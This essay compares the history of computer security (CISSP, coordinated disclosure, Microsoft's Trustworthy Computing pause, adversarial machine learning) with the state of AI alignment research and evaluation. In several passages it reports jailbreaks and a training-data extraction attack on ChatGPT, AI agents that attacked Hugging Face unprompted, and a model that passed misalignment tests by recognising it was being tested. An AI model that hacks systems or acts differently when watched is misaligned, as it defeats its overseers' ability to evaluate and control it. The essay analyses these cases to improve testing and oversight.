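Most computer security jobs don't require a doctorate. In the 1980s, employers wanted a quick way to tell whether an applicant knew the basics, but there was no common degree they could ask for. Several professional groups met in November 1988 to discuss a shared certificate, and the following year they founded a nonprofit, now called ISC2, to run it. Agreeing on what a practitioner should know took until 1992, and the exam for the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) followed in 1994.

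The CISSP exam covers eight areas, including risk management, network security and software development. Most of the questions are multiple choice. Candidates also need five years of paid work in at least two of the areas, although a degree can replace one year, and an existing holder has to vouch for them. Holders must keep up their training to stay certified.

From 2004 the Defense Department required people who protected its systems, including contractors, to hold an approved commercial certificate, and it matched certificates to levels of seniority. The department had tens of thousands of these workers and no practical way to examine each one itself. Commercial exams already existed, and outside bodies checked how they were run. The CISSP, which had been an advantage for many jobs, became a requirement for them.

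In 2023 the department relaxed the rule so that a suitable degree or training course could count instead, but certificates remain in use. The Pentagon opened a new apprenticeship to applicants in July 2026. Its graduates will earn industry certificates and qualify for civilian security jobs, according to *DOW Opens Applications for Cyber Apprenticeship Program* (Jamison, 2026).

Critics say the CISSP exam tests recall more than skill and covers many topics in little depth. For example, a candidate can answer a question on the Bell–LaPadula model by remembering "no read up, no write down", without ever having seen a print spooler break the second rule. A rival certificate, the OSCP, gives candidates almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and then requires a written report. This is a better test of whether someone can attack a system, but it reveals little about whether they could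 run a bank's security department, which is closer to what the CISSP is for.

The criticism is strongest when employers treat the certificate as proof of expertise. The certificate is easier to defend as a minimum standard, because the work requirement excludes people who have only memorised a book. It is hard to find good evidence on whether certified staff protect computers better than uncertified staff.

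### Who works on alignment

Alignment may already have more full-time researchers than academic security had in 2005. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the 1,100 or so people in AI safety in 2025 were not all alignment researchers, and PITAC counted only people at universities. Professors and doctoral students in alignment are harder to count, because a professor who studies how neural networks represent information may describe the work as alignment research, ordinary machine learning, or both, depending on the audience. Computer security had the same problem, since a security thesis could also be classed as work on operating systems or databases.

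Much of the training in alignment happens outside degree programmes. MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley, pairs each new researcher with an experienced mentor for about three months, and some fellows stay longer. Recent groups have had about 100 fellows, nearly twice Spafford's estimate of the number of security doctorates the whole country produced in a year. MATS says that about 80% of its earlier graduates work on AI safety, many of them at AI companies or nonprofits. That is a good record, but MATS selects people who already want to do this work, so some would probably have entered the field without it.

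With close help, a new researcher can finish a first project in three months, but that is usually too little time to learn how to choose a problem, abandon a bad one and supervise somebody else. People normally learn those skills during a doctorate. A field that relies on short fellowships can therefore produce many junior researchers and still lack mentors for the next group. Many people want to join the field, and the Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowship.

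Universities have begun to offer courses on AI safety. Stanford has taught an introductory course, and Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course in 2025. Beginners can also take online courses from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that gives certificates to those who finish.

Support for doctoral students can be very modest. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* announced in October 2026 that Mace AI would fund one student at the University of Virginia. The money covers one academic year and can be renewed, while an American doctorate usually takes about five. Mace AI tests other companies' AI agents for weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in the research. Long-term company support was also rare at Spafford's four centres. In their whole history, only three companies had supported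 them in most years.

The government's scholarships are also moving towards AI. NSF has renamed CyberCorps as CyberAICorps and added the security and resilience of AI systems to its subjects. According to MeriTalk, the first awards under the new name went to 14 colleges and universities in July 2026. The program would easily suit a student who wants to stop outsiders from tampering with a model. But a student studying why a model pursues the wrong goal might have to describe the project as security, much as earlier researchers described their interests in terms the Air Force would fund.

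The pay gap that worried Spafford is much wider in AI, where companies often offer several times a professor's salary and access to their newest models. Forgiving a student's debt can't match that, though the Act's teaching scheme might still suit people who want to teach but can't afford to start. Private donors could run a version of it. PITAC also recommended paying established researchers to move into security from other fields. This may be the quickest way to enlarge academic alignment, because a tenured statistician already has a salary, students and the trust of a department, and mainly needs a year or two to learn the subject.

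### Should alignment have its own certificate?

AI companies have hired alignment researchers without asking for a particular credential because their interviewers can judge the work directly, by reading an applicant's code, discussing a paper or setting a trial task. Chris Olah, who did much to found interpretability research, has no university degree. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind without a doctorate. A rule requiring formal qualifications would have excluded them, probably without any benefit.

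Professional certificates so far cover work related to alignment research, but not the research itself. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, which covers laws, risk assessment and company policy. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, offers one in managing AI security, open only to people who already hold the CISSP or ISACA's own equivalent. These certificates may help a company organise its use of AI, but they don't show that the holder could tell whether a model has hidden objectives.

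The case for a certificate is stronger outside the AI companies. A hospital or tax office that wants to use AI agents needs someone to set limits on them and check their work, but its managers can't assess an applicant's research. The CISSP was useful to employers who had the same problem when hiring security staff. Informal hiring also favours people who already know the right mentors, so an open exam would help an able engineer in Lagos who has never met anyone at MATS. A portfolio of papers and programs is also weaker evidence of ability now that AI can write both.

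However, exams need settled knowledge, and alignment has little. The CISSP's founders could draw on more than twenty years of practice and still took about three years to agree on a syllabus. An alignment syllabus written in 2023 would probably have included little about large teams of AI agents, which caused the field's best-known incident three years later. Exams are also slow to revise once teachers and publishers depend on them. A company could cite its certified staff as evidence that its models were safe, although a certificate would show only that the staff had passed an exam.

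For researchers, the objections to certification are decisive at present. Doctorates and publications are imperfect evidence of ability, but they don't require the field to agree on the right answers. For people who test and supervise AI systems, however, part of the work can be examined in practice. Examiners could give candidates the same test as auditing teams, which is to find a bad habit planted in a model, and could include some models with no such habit to catch people who raise false alarms. They would let candidates use AI tools, as the candidates would at work, and ask them to defend their conclusions in person. Examiners would also have to plant new habits every year, because revision guides would soon list the old ones.

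## How companies came to take security seriously

Many of the people who found flaws in commercial software in the 1990s were hackers with no certificate or degree in security, who broke into systems for enjoyment and shared what they learned. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security*, in the mid-1990s, after a wave of arrests and hostile press coverage, some of them began telling software companies what they had found. The companies often dismissed the flaws as "theoretical" and told customers that the only danger came from hackers.

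### Publishing the flaws

Some hackers responded with full disclosure, which meant publishing everything about a flaw at once, sometimes including a program that exploited it. Their main outlet was Bugtraq, a public mailing list that started in 1993. CERT, the response centre founded after the Morris worm, also collected reports, but in those years it kept the details private until the manufacturer had a fix, however long that took.

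A company had little reason to fix a flaw quickly while it stayed secret. Repairs took programmers away from features that sold, and break-ins harmed customers, who often never learned which flaw had let the intruder in. Once a flaw was public, customers could see that the company knew about it and had done nothing. Administrators could also protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty program. But attackers could read the published details too, and many customers had never heard of Bugtraq, a mailing list where flaws were disclosed.

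Other hackers wrote tools that made the flaws hard to dismiss. In 1998 a group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, which let even an unskilled person control a Windows computer remotely. The L0pht, a group in Boston, released a program that recovered Windows passwords, officially to help administrators whose users had forgotten them. The program exploited an old format in which Windows converted a password to capitals, split it into two seven-character halves and scrambled each half separately. An attacker could therefore find a 14-character password of letters and digits in at most 78 billion guesses, compared with up to about 6 billion trillion if Windows had not split it.

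On 19 May 1998, seven members of the L0pht testified to a Senate committee under their hacker names. CNNfn reported their boast that they could take down the entire internet in half an hour. Experts told CBS News that such claims might be hyperbole, but Senator John Glenn took them seriously, calling computer attacks "a whole new way of making warfare". Peter Neumann, who had worked on the PSOS operating system, also testified, and warned that few people would admit the need for serious change "until high-visibility disasters occur" (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Weak Computer Security in the Government*, 1998).

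The National Security Archive (2019) counts the L0pht's Senate hearing among the first congressional hearings specifically on cybersecurity, although Spafford had testified to a House committee on a similar subject a year earlier. Congress did not respond by making software companies fix their products. The hearing helped the L0pht more than it helped the group's cause, because senators had treated its members as experts. In 2000 the group merged with @stake, a new security firm that advertised the hackers it employed.

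### A private warning and a deadline

Hackers and companies gradually worked out a compromise, now called coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder tells the company privately, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The company confirms the flaw and prepares a repair.
3. Both publish at the same time, and the company credits the finder.
4. If the company misses a deadline, the finder publishes anyway.

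In 2000, CERT began giving companies 45 days before it published a flaw, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, later chose 90. Companies accepted this because it gave them time to write a fix, and finders accepted it because the threat of publication remained. Finders also received public credit, which helped them get jobs. Few universities taught security at the time, and a list of acknowledged discoveries was a credential that employers could check.

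Companies also began to pay outsiders who reported security flaws, through schemes called bug bounties. Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995, but most large companies refused for years to pay people they regarded as troublemakers. Microsoft began only in 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' defences. By 2020, 1,700 companies and government agencies were using HackerOne, a firm that runs bounties for others, according to HackerOne's own figure, reported by Security Magazine.

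A bounty can also weaken the bargain, because some companies pay only if the finder keeps the flaw secret until they permit disclosure, which removes the deadline. A finder who needs the money may agree, and the company can then leave the flaw unfixed under no more pressure than it faced in 1995.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In June 2001 Microsoft and the security firm eEye together announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and released a patch. The following month a worm called Code Red used the flaw to infect more than 350,000 computers in less than a day. Some critics blamed eEye for publishing too much detail, but the patch had been available for a month and many victims had not installed it. Windows 2000 Server switched the web server on by default, so some owners did not know they were running it.

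A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. The day after it appeared, Gartner, a technology advisory firm, recommended that companies hit by both worms look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Free competing software was already popular, so customers could take that advice.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, wrote to all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. Within weeks the company stopped work on new Windows features. Thousands of developers took training, reviewed old code and looked for ways to attack their own components. Managers had planned on about a month, but the work took nearly two.

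Windows Server 2003, the first version finished after the pause, went on sale in April 2003. By July Microsoft had to repair a critical flaw in it that the reviewers had missed. In August the Blaster worm used the same flaw to spread through older versions of Windows.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

A single review could not cover code written later, so in 2004 Microsoft made a set of security steps, called the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products. Steven Lipner, who had cancelled Digital's VAX kernel in 1990, created and led the team responsible.

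Code Red's flaw is a good example of what the steps were for. The worm sent the web server a request containing a long row of the letter N. A component that handled searches had set aside too little room for it, the same kind of mistake that the Morris worm had exploited almost thirteen years earlier. Under the Lifecycle, a team building that component would go through these stages:

- **Training.** Programmers learn how such mistakes happen and how attackers use them.
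- **Requirements.** The team gets a security adviser and agrees in advance which flaws are serious enough to stop a release.
- **Design.** The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the product and marks where it arrives from strangers. For each such point, they ask what an attacker could do, such as impersonate a user or alter a file. They switch off whatever most customers don't need. Most editions of Windows Server 2003 did not install the web server unless the customer asked for it.
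- **Coding.** The team avoids a list of banned functions, including those that copy text without checking its length, and runs tools that search the code for known mistakes.
- **Testing.** Programs called fuzzers bombard the product with malformed input, such as a very long row of Ns.
- **Final review.** Security staff from outside the team decide whether the product is ready to ship.
- **Response.** After release, named people handle reports of flaws. They also work out why the earlier steps missed each one, so that the company can change the training or the tools.

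All this makes common mistakes rarer and limits the harm when one gets through, but it doesn't provide the proof of security that Roger Schell had wanted from the security kernel. Its effect is hard to measure, because the number of published flaws in a product also rises when more people look for them.

### Which pressures worked

Customers probably did the most to change Microsoft. Hackers had embarrassed the company for years without much effect, and Back Orifice led only to a public argument about who was to blame. After Code Red and Nimda, customers were paying to clean up their computers, and a well-known adviser was telling them to consider leaving. The embarrassment still mattered, because the hackers had spent years explaining publicly that the flaws were Microsoft's responsibility, which made it hard for the company to blame someone else when the worms came.

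Microsoft already had staff who knew how to carry out Gates's order, because a small group there had been advising Windows developers on security. By the early 2000s the company was also recruiting from among the hackers it had once denounced.

Law contributed little at this stage. Software licences disclaimed almost all liability for flaws. In August 2002 the Federal Trade Commission made Microsoft accept outside audits of the security of Passport, its online login service, but that was seven months after the memo. Official security evaluations did not help either. Lipner notes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack", and Windows 2000 received its Common Criteria certificate fifteen months after Code Red had spread through it.

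Goerzen and Coleman argue that many hackers lost their willingness to antagonise software companies once they worked for them. In September 2003, @stake parted with its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, immediately after he co-wrote a paper calling Microsoft's dominance a danger to security. Microsoft, a client of @stake, denied any part in his departure.

### Alignment teams inside AI companies

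Several AI companies hired alignment researchers from the start, so the researchers did not have to break into the companies' systems to get noticed. These in-house teams have great influence in the field because they can study the newest models, and only they can change how a company trains its models. But their position depends on the company's priorities. In 2023 OpenAI promised its team for aligning superhuman systems a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it disbanded the team ten months later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said as he resigned that safety had been losing out to products.

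Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, whereas Gates's memo had told Microsoft to put security ahead of new features. The Lifecycle was also more awkward to remove than OpenAI's team, because every product had to pass through it before release. A company can close a separate research team without delaying any product, but staff notice when executives overrule a required review.

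After the misalignment incidents of 2026, Cotra notes, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. This is the closest thing in AI to the Windows pause, but Microsoft's developers knew what an unchecked copy of text looked like and could search for it. Alignment teams agree far less about what to look for in a model, so it is harder for them to say when training can safely return to full speed.

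### Evaluators inside the building

Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers all of its agents, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

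In February 2026 METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes access to each company's most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged closer and more lasting access. Then in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too.

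Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on those terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
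|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company can remove | Material in categories agreed beforehand; Anthropic decides what falls in them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
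| What the evaluator can do about it | Publish without a veto | Explain how the removals affect its conclusions | Say so if they mattered, and send the full text to a committee of OpenAI's board |

The terms for METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the length of Apollo's stay comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment beyond the cost of computing.

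Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

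Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that criticism but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. He is right that it is an improvement. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may be useful to OpenAI, but the public should not count it as independent scrutiny.

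OpenAI's rules include a "responsible disclosure" period, a term from software security, but embedded evaluators depend on the company more than independent hackers did. A hacker who found a flaw in Windows had a copy of Windows at home and could publish the flaw even if the company objected. An embedded evaluator works on the company's machines, under a contract, and needs the company's goodwill to come back. The right to describe what a report leaves out partly substitutes for the freedom to publish. When Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment, METR could still say so and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't choose between them without seeing it.

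Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government and have a legal right to the bank's records, but METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines. METR is freer to publish what it finds, because bank examiners' findings about a particular bank are normally confidential. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. Geer's departure from @stake is a good reason for the companies not to provide that money.

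### Reporting a flaw in a model

Most people who find something wrong with an AI model will never work at the company that made it. The disclosure bargain from software security has already worked for some of them. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print passages it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later.

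These researchers worked at Google DeepMind and universities, so they had lawyers and reputations to protect them, which a lone user lacks. AI companies' terms often forbid testing that reveals flaws, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. In 2025 a larger group led by Longpre also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a coordinating centre that would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw.

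The second proposal would give AI something like CERT, which makes sense because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Software researchers didn't get comparable protection until 2022, when the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Robert Tappan Morris was convicted.

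AI companies also pay bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safety training. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked on many forbidden questions. Bounties work well for jailbreaks because the finder can submit the exact text and the company can test it. They work less well for a suspicion that a model sometimes deceives its users, because the finder has nothing as definite to submit.

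### When there is no patch

A company that received a report of the Code Red flaw could send the long row of Ns, watch the web server fail, correct the code and send the Ns again to check the fix. A misaligned tendency is harder to reproduce because the same model can behave well on one attempt and badly on the next. Suppose a user reports that a model sabotaged a task, and the model does this on average once in every 1,000 attempts. If the company repeats the task 1,000 times, it has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

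After retraining the model, the company needs just as many attempts to be reasonably sure that the tendency has become rarer. Even then, the result applies only to situations like the test. The model may have learned to behave well only in that task, or only when it detects a test.

Repairs can also hide a problem without removing it. After the discovery about repeated words, OpenAI began blocking such requests, but the model still contained the memorised text. Nasr's group warned that blocking one way of extracting it did not fix the underlying flaw. A programmer can find and replace the line of code that let Code Red in, but nobody can yet do the same for most of what a large model has learned.

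AI companies have one advantage that Microsoft lacked in 2001. They run most of their models on their own computers, so a fix protects every customer at once, without anyone having to install it. This isn't true of models published for anyone to download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

A 90-day deadline for a fix would therefore make little sense for many alignment flaws. A company could instead agree to confirm the report within a fixed time, publish how often it saw the behaviour and in how many attempts, and say what it would stop using the model for in the meantime. If the company did nothing, the finder would publish the flaw, as contributors to Bugtraq did.

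## Adversarial machine learning, a field with many papers and few working defences

A company that repaired the flaw Code Red exploited could check the repair by sending the long row of Ns again. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how AI models behave when someone is trying to make them fail, can check many of their own repairs almost as easily. The field developed between computer security and machine learning, and it has much of what alignment researchers want, including academic posts, thousands of papers and a place at the leading conferences in both subjects. Yet it has made little progress on its best-known problem, so its record is a good test of whether academic standing leads to technical progress.

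### The cat and the guacamole

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. Nicholas Carlini (2024) illustrated it for alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He showed them a photograph that a leading image classifier labelled a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people could hardly see, the same classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

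Misclassifying a picture of a cat as guacamole is unlikely to harm anyone, but it shows that a model can do very well on ordinary inputs and fail badly on inputs that someone has chosen to fool it. Jailbreaks show that language models have a similar weakness.

Defences for image classifiers are unusually easy to test because the tester can reuse the method that trained the model. In training, a program measures how wrong the model's answers are, works out which small changes to the model's internal numbers would reduce the error, makes them, and repeats. A tester keeps those numbers fixed and changes the image's pixels to increase the error. Ordinary software has no equivalent method, so people have to hunt for its bugs one at a time. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new defence for images worked.

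### Nine thousand papers

By Carlini's count, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years. Many proposed defences, and he has spent much of his career showing that such defences do not work.

Carlini's demonstration used a defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the "big four" security conferences. Its designers had trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and it labelled 92% of unaltered pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to about 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was not working. He changed one character in the test, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

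Every field publishes some bad papers, so Carlini also looked at the best work. In 2020 researchers released AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that made it possible to compare defences fairly. The best scores on CIFAR-10 had climbed steadily until then and would have reached roughly 90% by 2024 at the same rate, but they levelled off.

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record for accuracy on adversarially altered pictures by three points, to 74%, while ordinary classifiers scored nearly 100% on unaltered ones. They predicted that bigger models and more data would stop helping at about 90%. People would probably do no better, because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like their original category. The 74% dates from before AI agents could run this kind of research by themselves, so it is weak evidence of what a determined effort could reach in 2026.

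### Does standing bring progress?

Adversarial machine learning gained researchers and publications from its standing as a field, but they did not solve the problem of defending models. Reviewers at a leading conference accepted a paper on a defence even though its own results contained a warning sign. Researchers could also get credit for a new defence long before anyone broke it, so they had a reason to propose many defences and test each one lightly.

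The field's standing was still useful. It allowed people like Carlini to make a career of breaking other people's defences, and it meant there was a large community to adopt a shared test like AutoAttack. Without that test, researchers might have gone on reporting improvements that weren't real. They learned that they were making little progress on defences, which is worth knowing, but they didn't learn how to make more.

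The problem may have been too hard. Researchers assumed an attacker who could see the whole model and alter any pixel, and Carlini conceded that this may have been too demanding. Cryptographers assume similarly powerful attackers and still produce ciphers that work. But they can double the number of keys an attacker has to try by adding a single bit to the key, with almost no extra computation for the user. Nobody has found anything comparable for image classifiers. The problem itself probably explains more of the difference between the two fields than their institutions do.

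### Why alignment may be harder

Carlini thought alignment researchers had chosen a worse problem. An image defence has an exact goal, which is to give the altered picture its original label. Preventing a model from ever explaining how to build a bomb is a less exact goal, because there is no formula for deciding whether an answer contains such an explanation.

Even with that formula, an automatic search would need a measure of whether it was getting closer to a failure, and a result of 0 or 1 doesn't provide one. Researchers use rough substitutes for this measure, but a model that passes a substitute may still fail when someone asks in a different way. Text is also made of separate words, so a tester can't adjust it gradually, as they could the brightness of a pixel. Carlini expected that many papers would claim a model was robust without defining the word, and that nobody would have a reliable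 way to check those claims.

Later evidence partly supports his view. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Against most of the 12 defences, the attacks by Nasr's group succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Automatic testing has improved since then. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug-bounty participants combined, in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. This weakens Carlini's claim that nobody can test a language model's defences automatically, at least for one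 narrow kind of misuse. But getting better at attacking the filters doesn't by itself make them harder to beat.

### Two replies to Carlini

Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, raised with Carlini the idea that text would be easier to defend than images. An image may contain a million numbers, and an attacker can nudge each one by any amount. A text prompt might have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000. Carlini agreed that this could make the defender's job much easier, but he worried that a researcher might solve the problem and have no way of showing it. Anthropic's automated system helps with this, because there is some reason to trust a filter that survives a strong search for attacks.

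The second reply is that alignment doesn't have to hold up in the worst case. Quintin Pope's argument that training has no adversary supports this, as does Carlini's own advice to avoid any version of the alignment problem that includes adversarial examples. For instance, a company might stop trying to build a model that no user can ever trick, and aim for one that doesn't try to deceive users, while monitoring for abuse and closing the accounts of people who attempt it. It can monitor use and close accounts only for models that run on its own computers.

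Carlini defended thinking about attackers anyway, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, it won't happen by chance either. That is correct, but the converse isn't, as Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program illustrates, because a model that an attacker can break can still be safe wherever nobody is trying to break it.

This reply is weaker for AI agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for weaknesses without any outsider telling them to. Developers who set aside the worst case need some other reason to think a capable agent won't look for it.

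### Is computer security a science?

If reviewers can accept a defence that fails after a one-character change, other security research may also be unreliable. Security researchers have criticised their own field. In 2001 Roger Schell complained of "pseudo-science and flying pigs", and in 2002 the cryptographer Adi Shamir called security outside cryptography a mess.

At the Defense Department's request, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, wrote *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010). The report concluded that a science of the subject existed but had serious gaps. This science had no laws of nature like those of physics, because people had built everything it studied. Nobody could definitively measure how secure a system was, because no measurement covers attacks that haven't been invented. Researchers also had no agreed way to report experiments so that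 others could repeat them, and journals and conferences did not require such reporting. JASON wanted reproducible experiments to be the highest priority.

JASON compared security to medicine and farming, where success takes constant attention because diseases and pests keep changing. The original Unix system allowed about nine quadrillion different passwords, which seemed plenty at the time. By 2010, a thousand processors, each making some 32 million guesses a second, could try them all in about three days. Any claim that a system is secure therefore needs a date. So does a claim that a model is aligned, because its developer may soon give it new tools or more freedom.

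Seven years later, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research and Paul van Oorschot of Carleton University reviewed the research that the government had encouraged. They could not easily identify any way in which work labelled "science of security" was more scientific than other security research. They relied mainly on the philosopher Karl Popper's test, that some possible observation could refute a scientific claim.

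Many security claims fail this test. One is that a password must have at least eight characters, including digits and symbols, to be secure. Refuting it would require a secure password that breaks the rule, but nobody can show that a password is secure, because an attacker may guess it tomorrow. A defender of the rule could instead define "secure" as able to withstand 100 trillion guesses. Anyone could then check the claim with arithmetic, but it would only repeat the definition and wouldn't establish that real attackers will stop at 100 trillion. Claims that some measure "improves security" have the same defect.

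In the late 1970s, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended requiring digits and symbols in passwords to stop people using English words. They assumed that users would choose something close to random instead. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was good advice but meant that nobody could easily check whether the first recommendation was working. Organisations enforced the rule for about thirty years without checking it. When researchers finally measured large collections of passwords, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect.

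Herley and van Oorschot think such claims explain why users have so many security instructions to follow. Anyone can argue for adding a precaution, but no evidence can show that one is unnecessary. Reform has been difficult. The organisers of one workshop spent three years trying to make authors state their hypotheses, but gave up enforcing the requirement because it would have left them with no papers.

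In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym reply that many complaints that security is unscientific depend on an old philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. They would ask why a scientific process is giving unsatisfactory results rather than whether it is scientific. They are probably right that the label matters little, but the password rule was a serious mistake under any philosophy of science, and a simple measurement would have exposed it.

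Work on adversarial examples is some of the best science in security by Popper's test of falsifiability. A designer claims a certain accuracy against input changes of a certain size, and Carlini can refute the claim in two days. Refutable claims keep researchers from believing in defences that don't work, but researchers still have to invent a working defence, and they haven't yet solved that problem.

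### Testing a claim about alignment

Alignment researchers make claims that are open to the same criticism. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training often generalises poorly. He meant that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow circumstances. It is not obvious what would refute this:

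| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| This classifier labels 60% of pictures correctly despite any change below a set size | Altered pictures on which it does worse |
| A password needs digits and symbols to be secure | Nothing, since nobody can show that a password will stay secure |
| Requiring digits and symbols makes people choose passwords that are harder to guess | Measurements of the passwords people choose |
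| Alignment training often generalises poorly | Unclear until someone defines "often" and "poorly" |

There is already evidence against Lindsey's statement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

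*Teaching Claude Why*, a study from May on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, reports that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better.

Someone who believes the claim could accept all of this without changing their mind, because "often" allows for any number of exceptions. That isn't a serious fault in Lindsey's post, which explained his team's plans and didn't report an experiment. But researchers would need a more precise version before they built on it. Chen's group has a suitable measure, which is the share of the gap between a model's first score and a perfect score that training closes. If training raises good behaviour from 60% to 90% on the test it targeted, it closes three-quarters of the gap, and if good behaviour rises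 only from 60% to 70% on a new test, it closes a quarter. Researchers could name 20 faults in advance and predict that, for most of them, training will close less than half as much of the gap on new tests as on the original ones. Ten or more exceptions would refute the prediction.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) attempts this kind of precision. It offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that people who disagree about this can compare numbers.

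The tests are the weak point. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that researchers can measure common failures but that measuring success is "enormously challenging". Herley and van Oorschot describe the same imbalance in security. Testing is even harder if a model recognises the test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an apparently perfect score of 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had realised it was being tested. Williams-King and colleagues note that some malicious software similarly looks for signs of an analyst's simulated computer, such as an unusually small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds them.

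After such a result, a critic can dismiss any good score by saying that the model had detected the test. The critic may be right, but if no score could count against this suspicion, it is as irrefutable as the password rule. Researchers can test the suspicion by looking inside the model for signs that it detected the test, then checking whether its behaviour changes when they suppress them. Lindsey's team is putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

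Developers could also apply Herley and van Oorschot's criticism to their own safeguards, which tend to accumulate for the same reason that password rules did. In a sealed test environment, a developer could turn off one safeguard at a time, plant some misbehaviour, and measure how much more of it gets through. Before starting, the developer should write down what result would persuade it to drop the safeguard.
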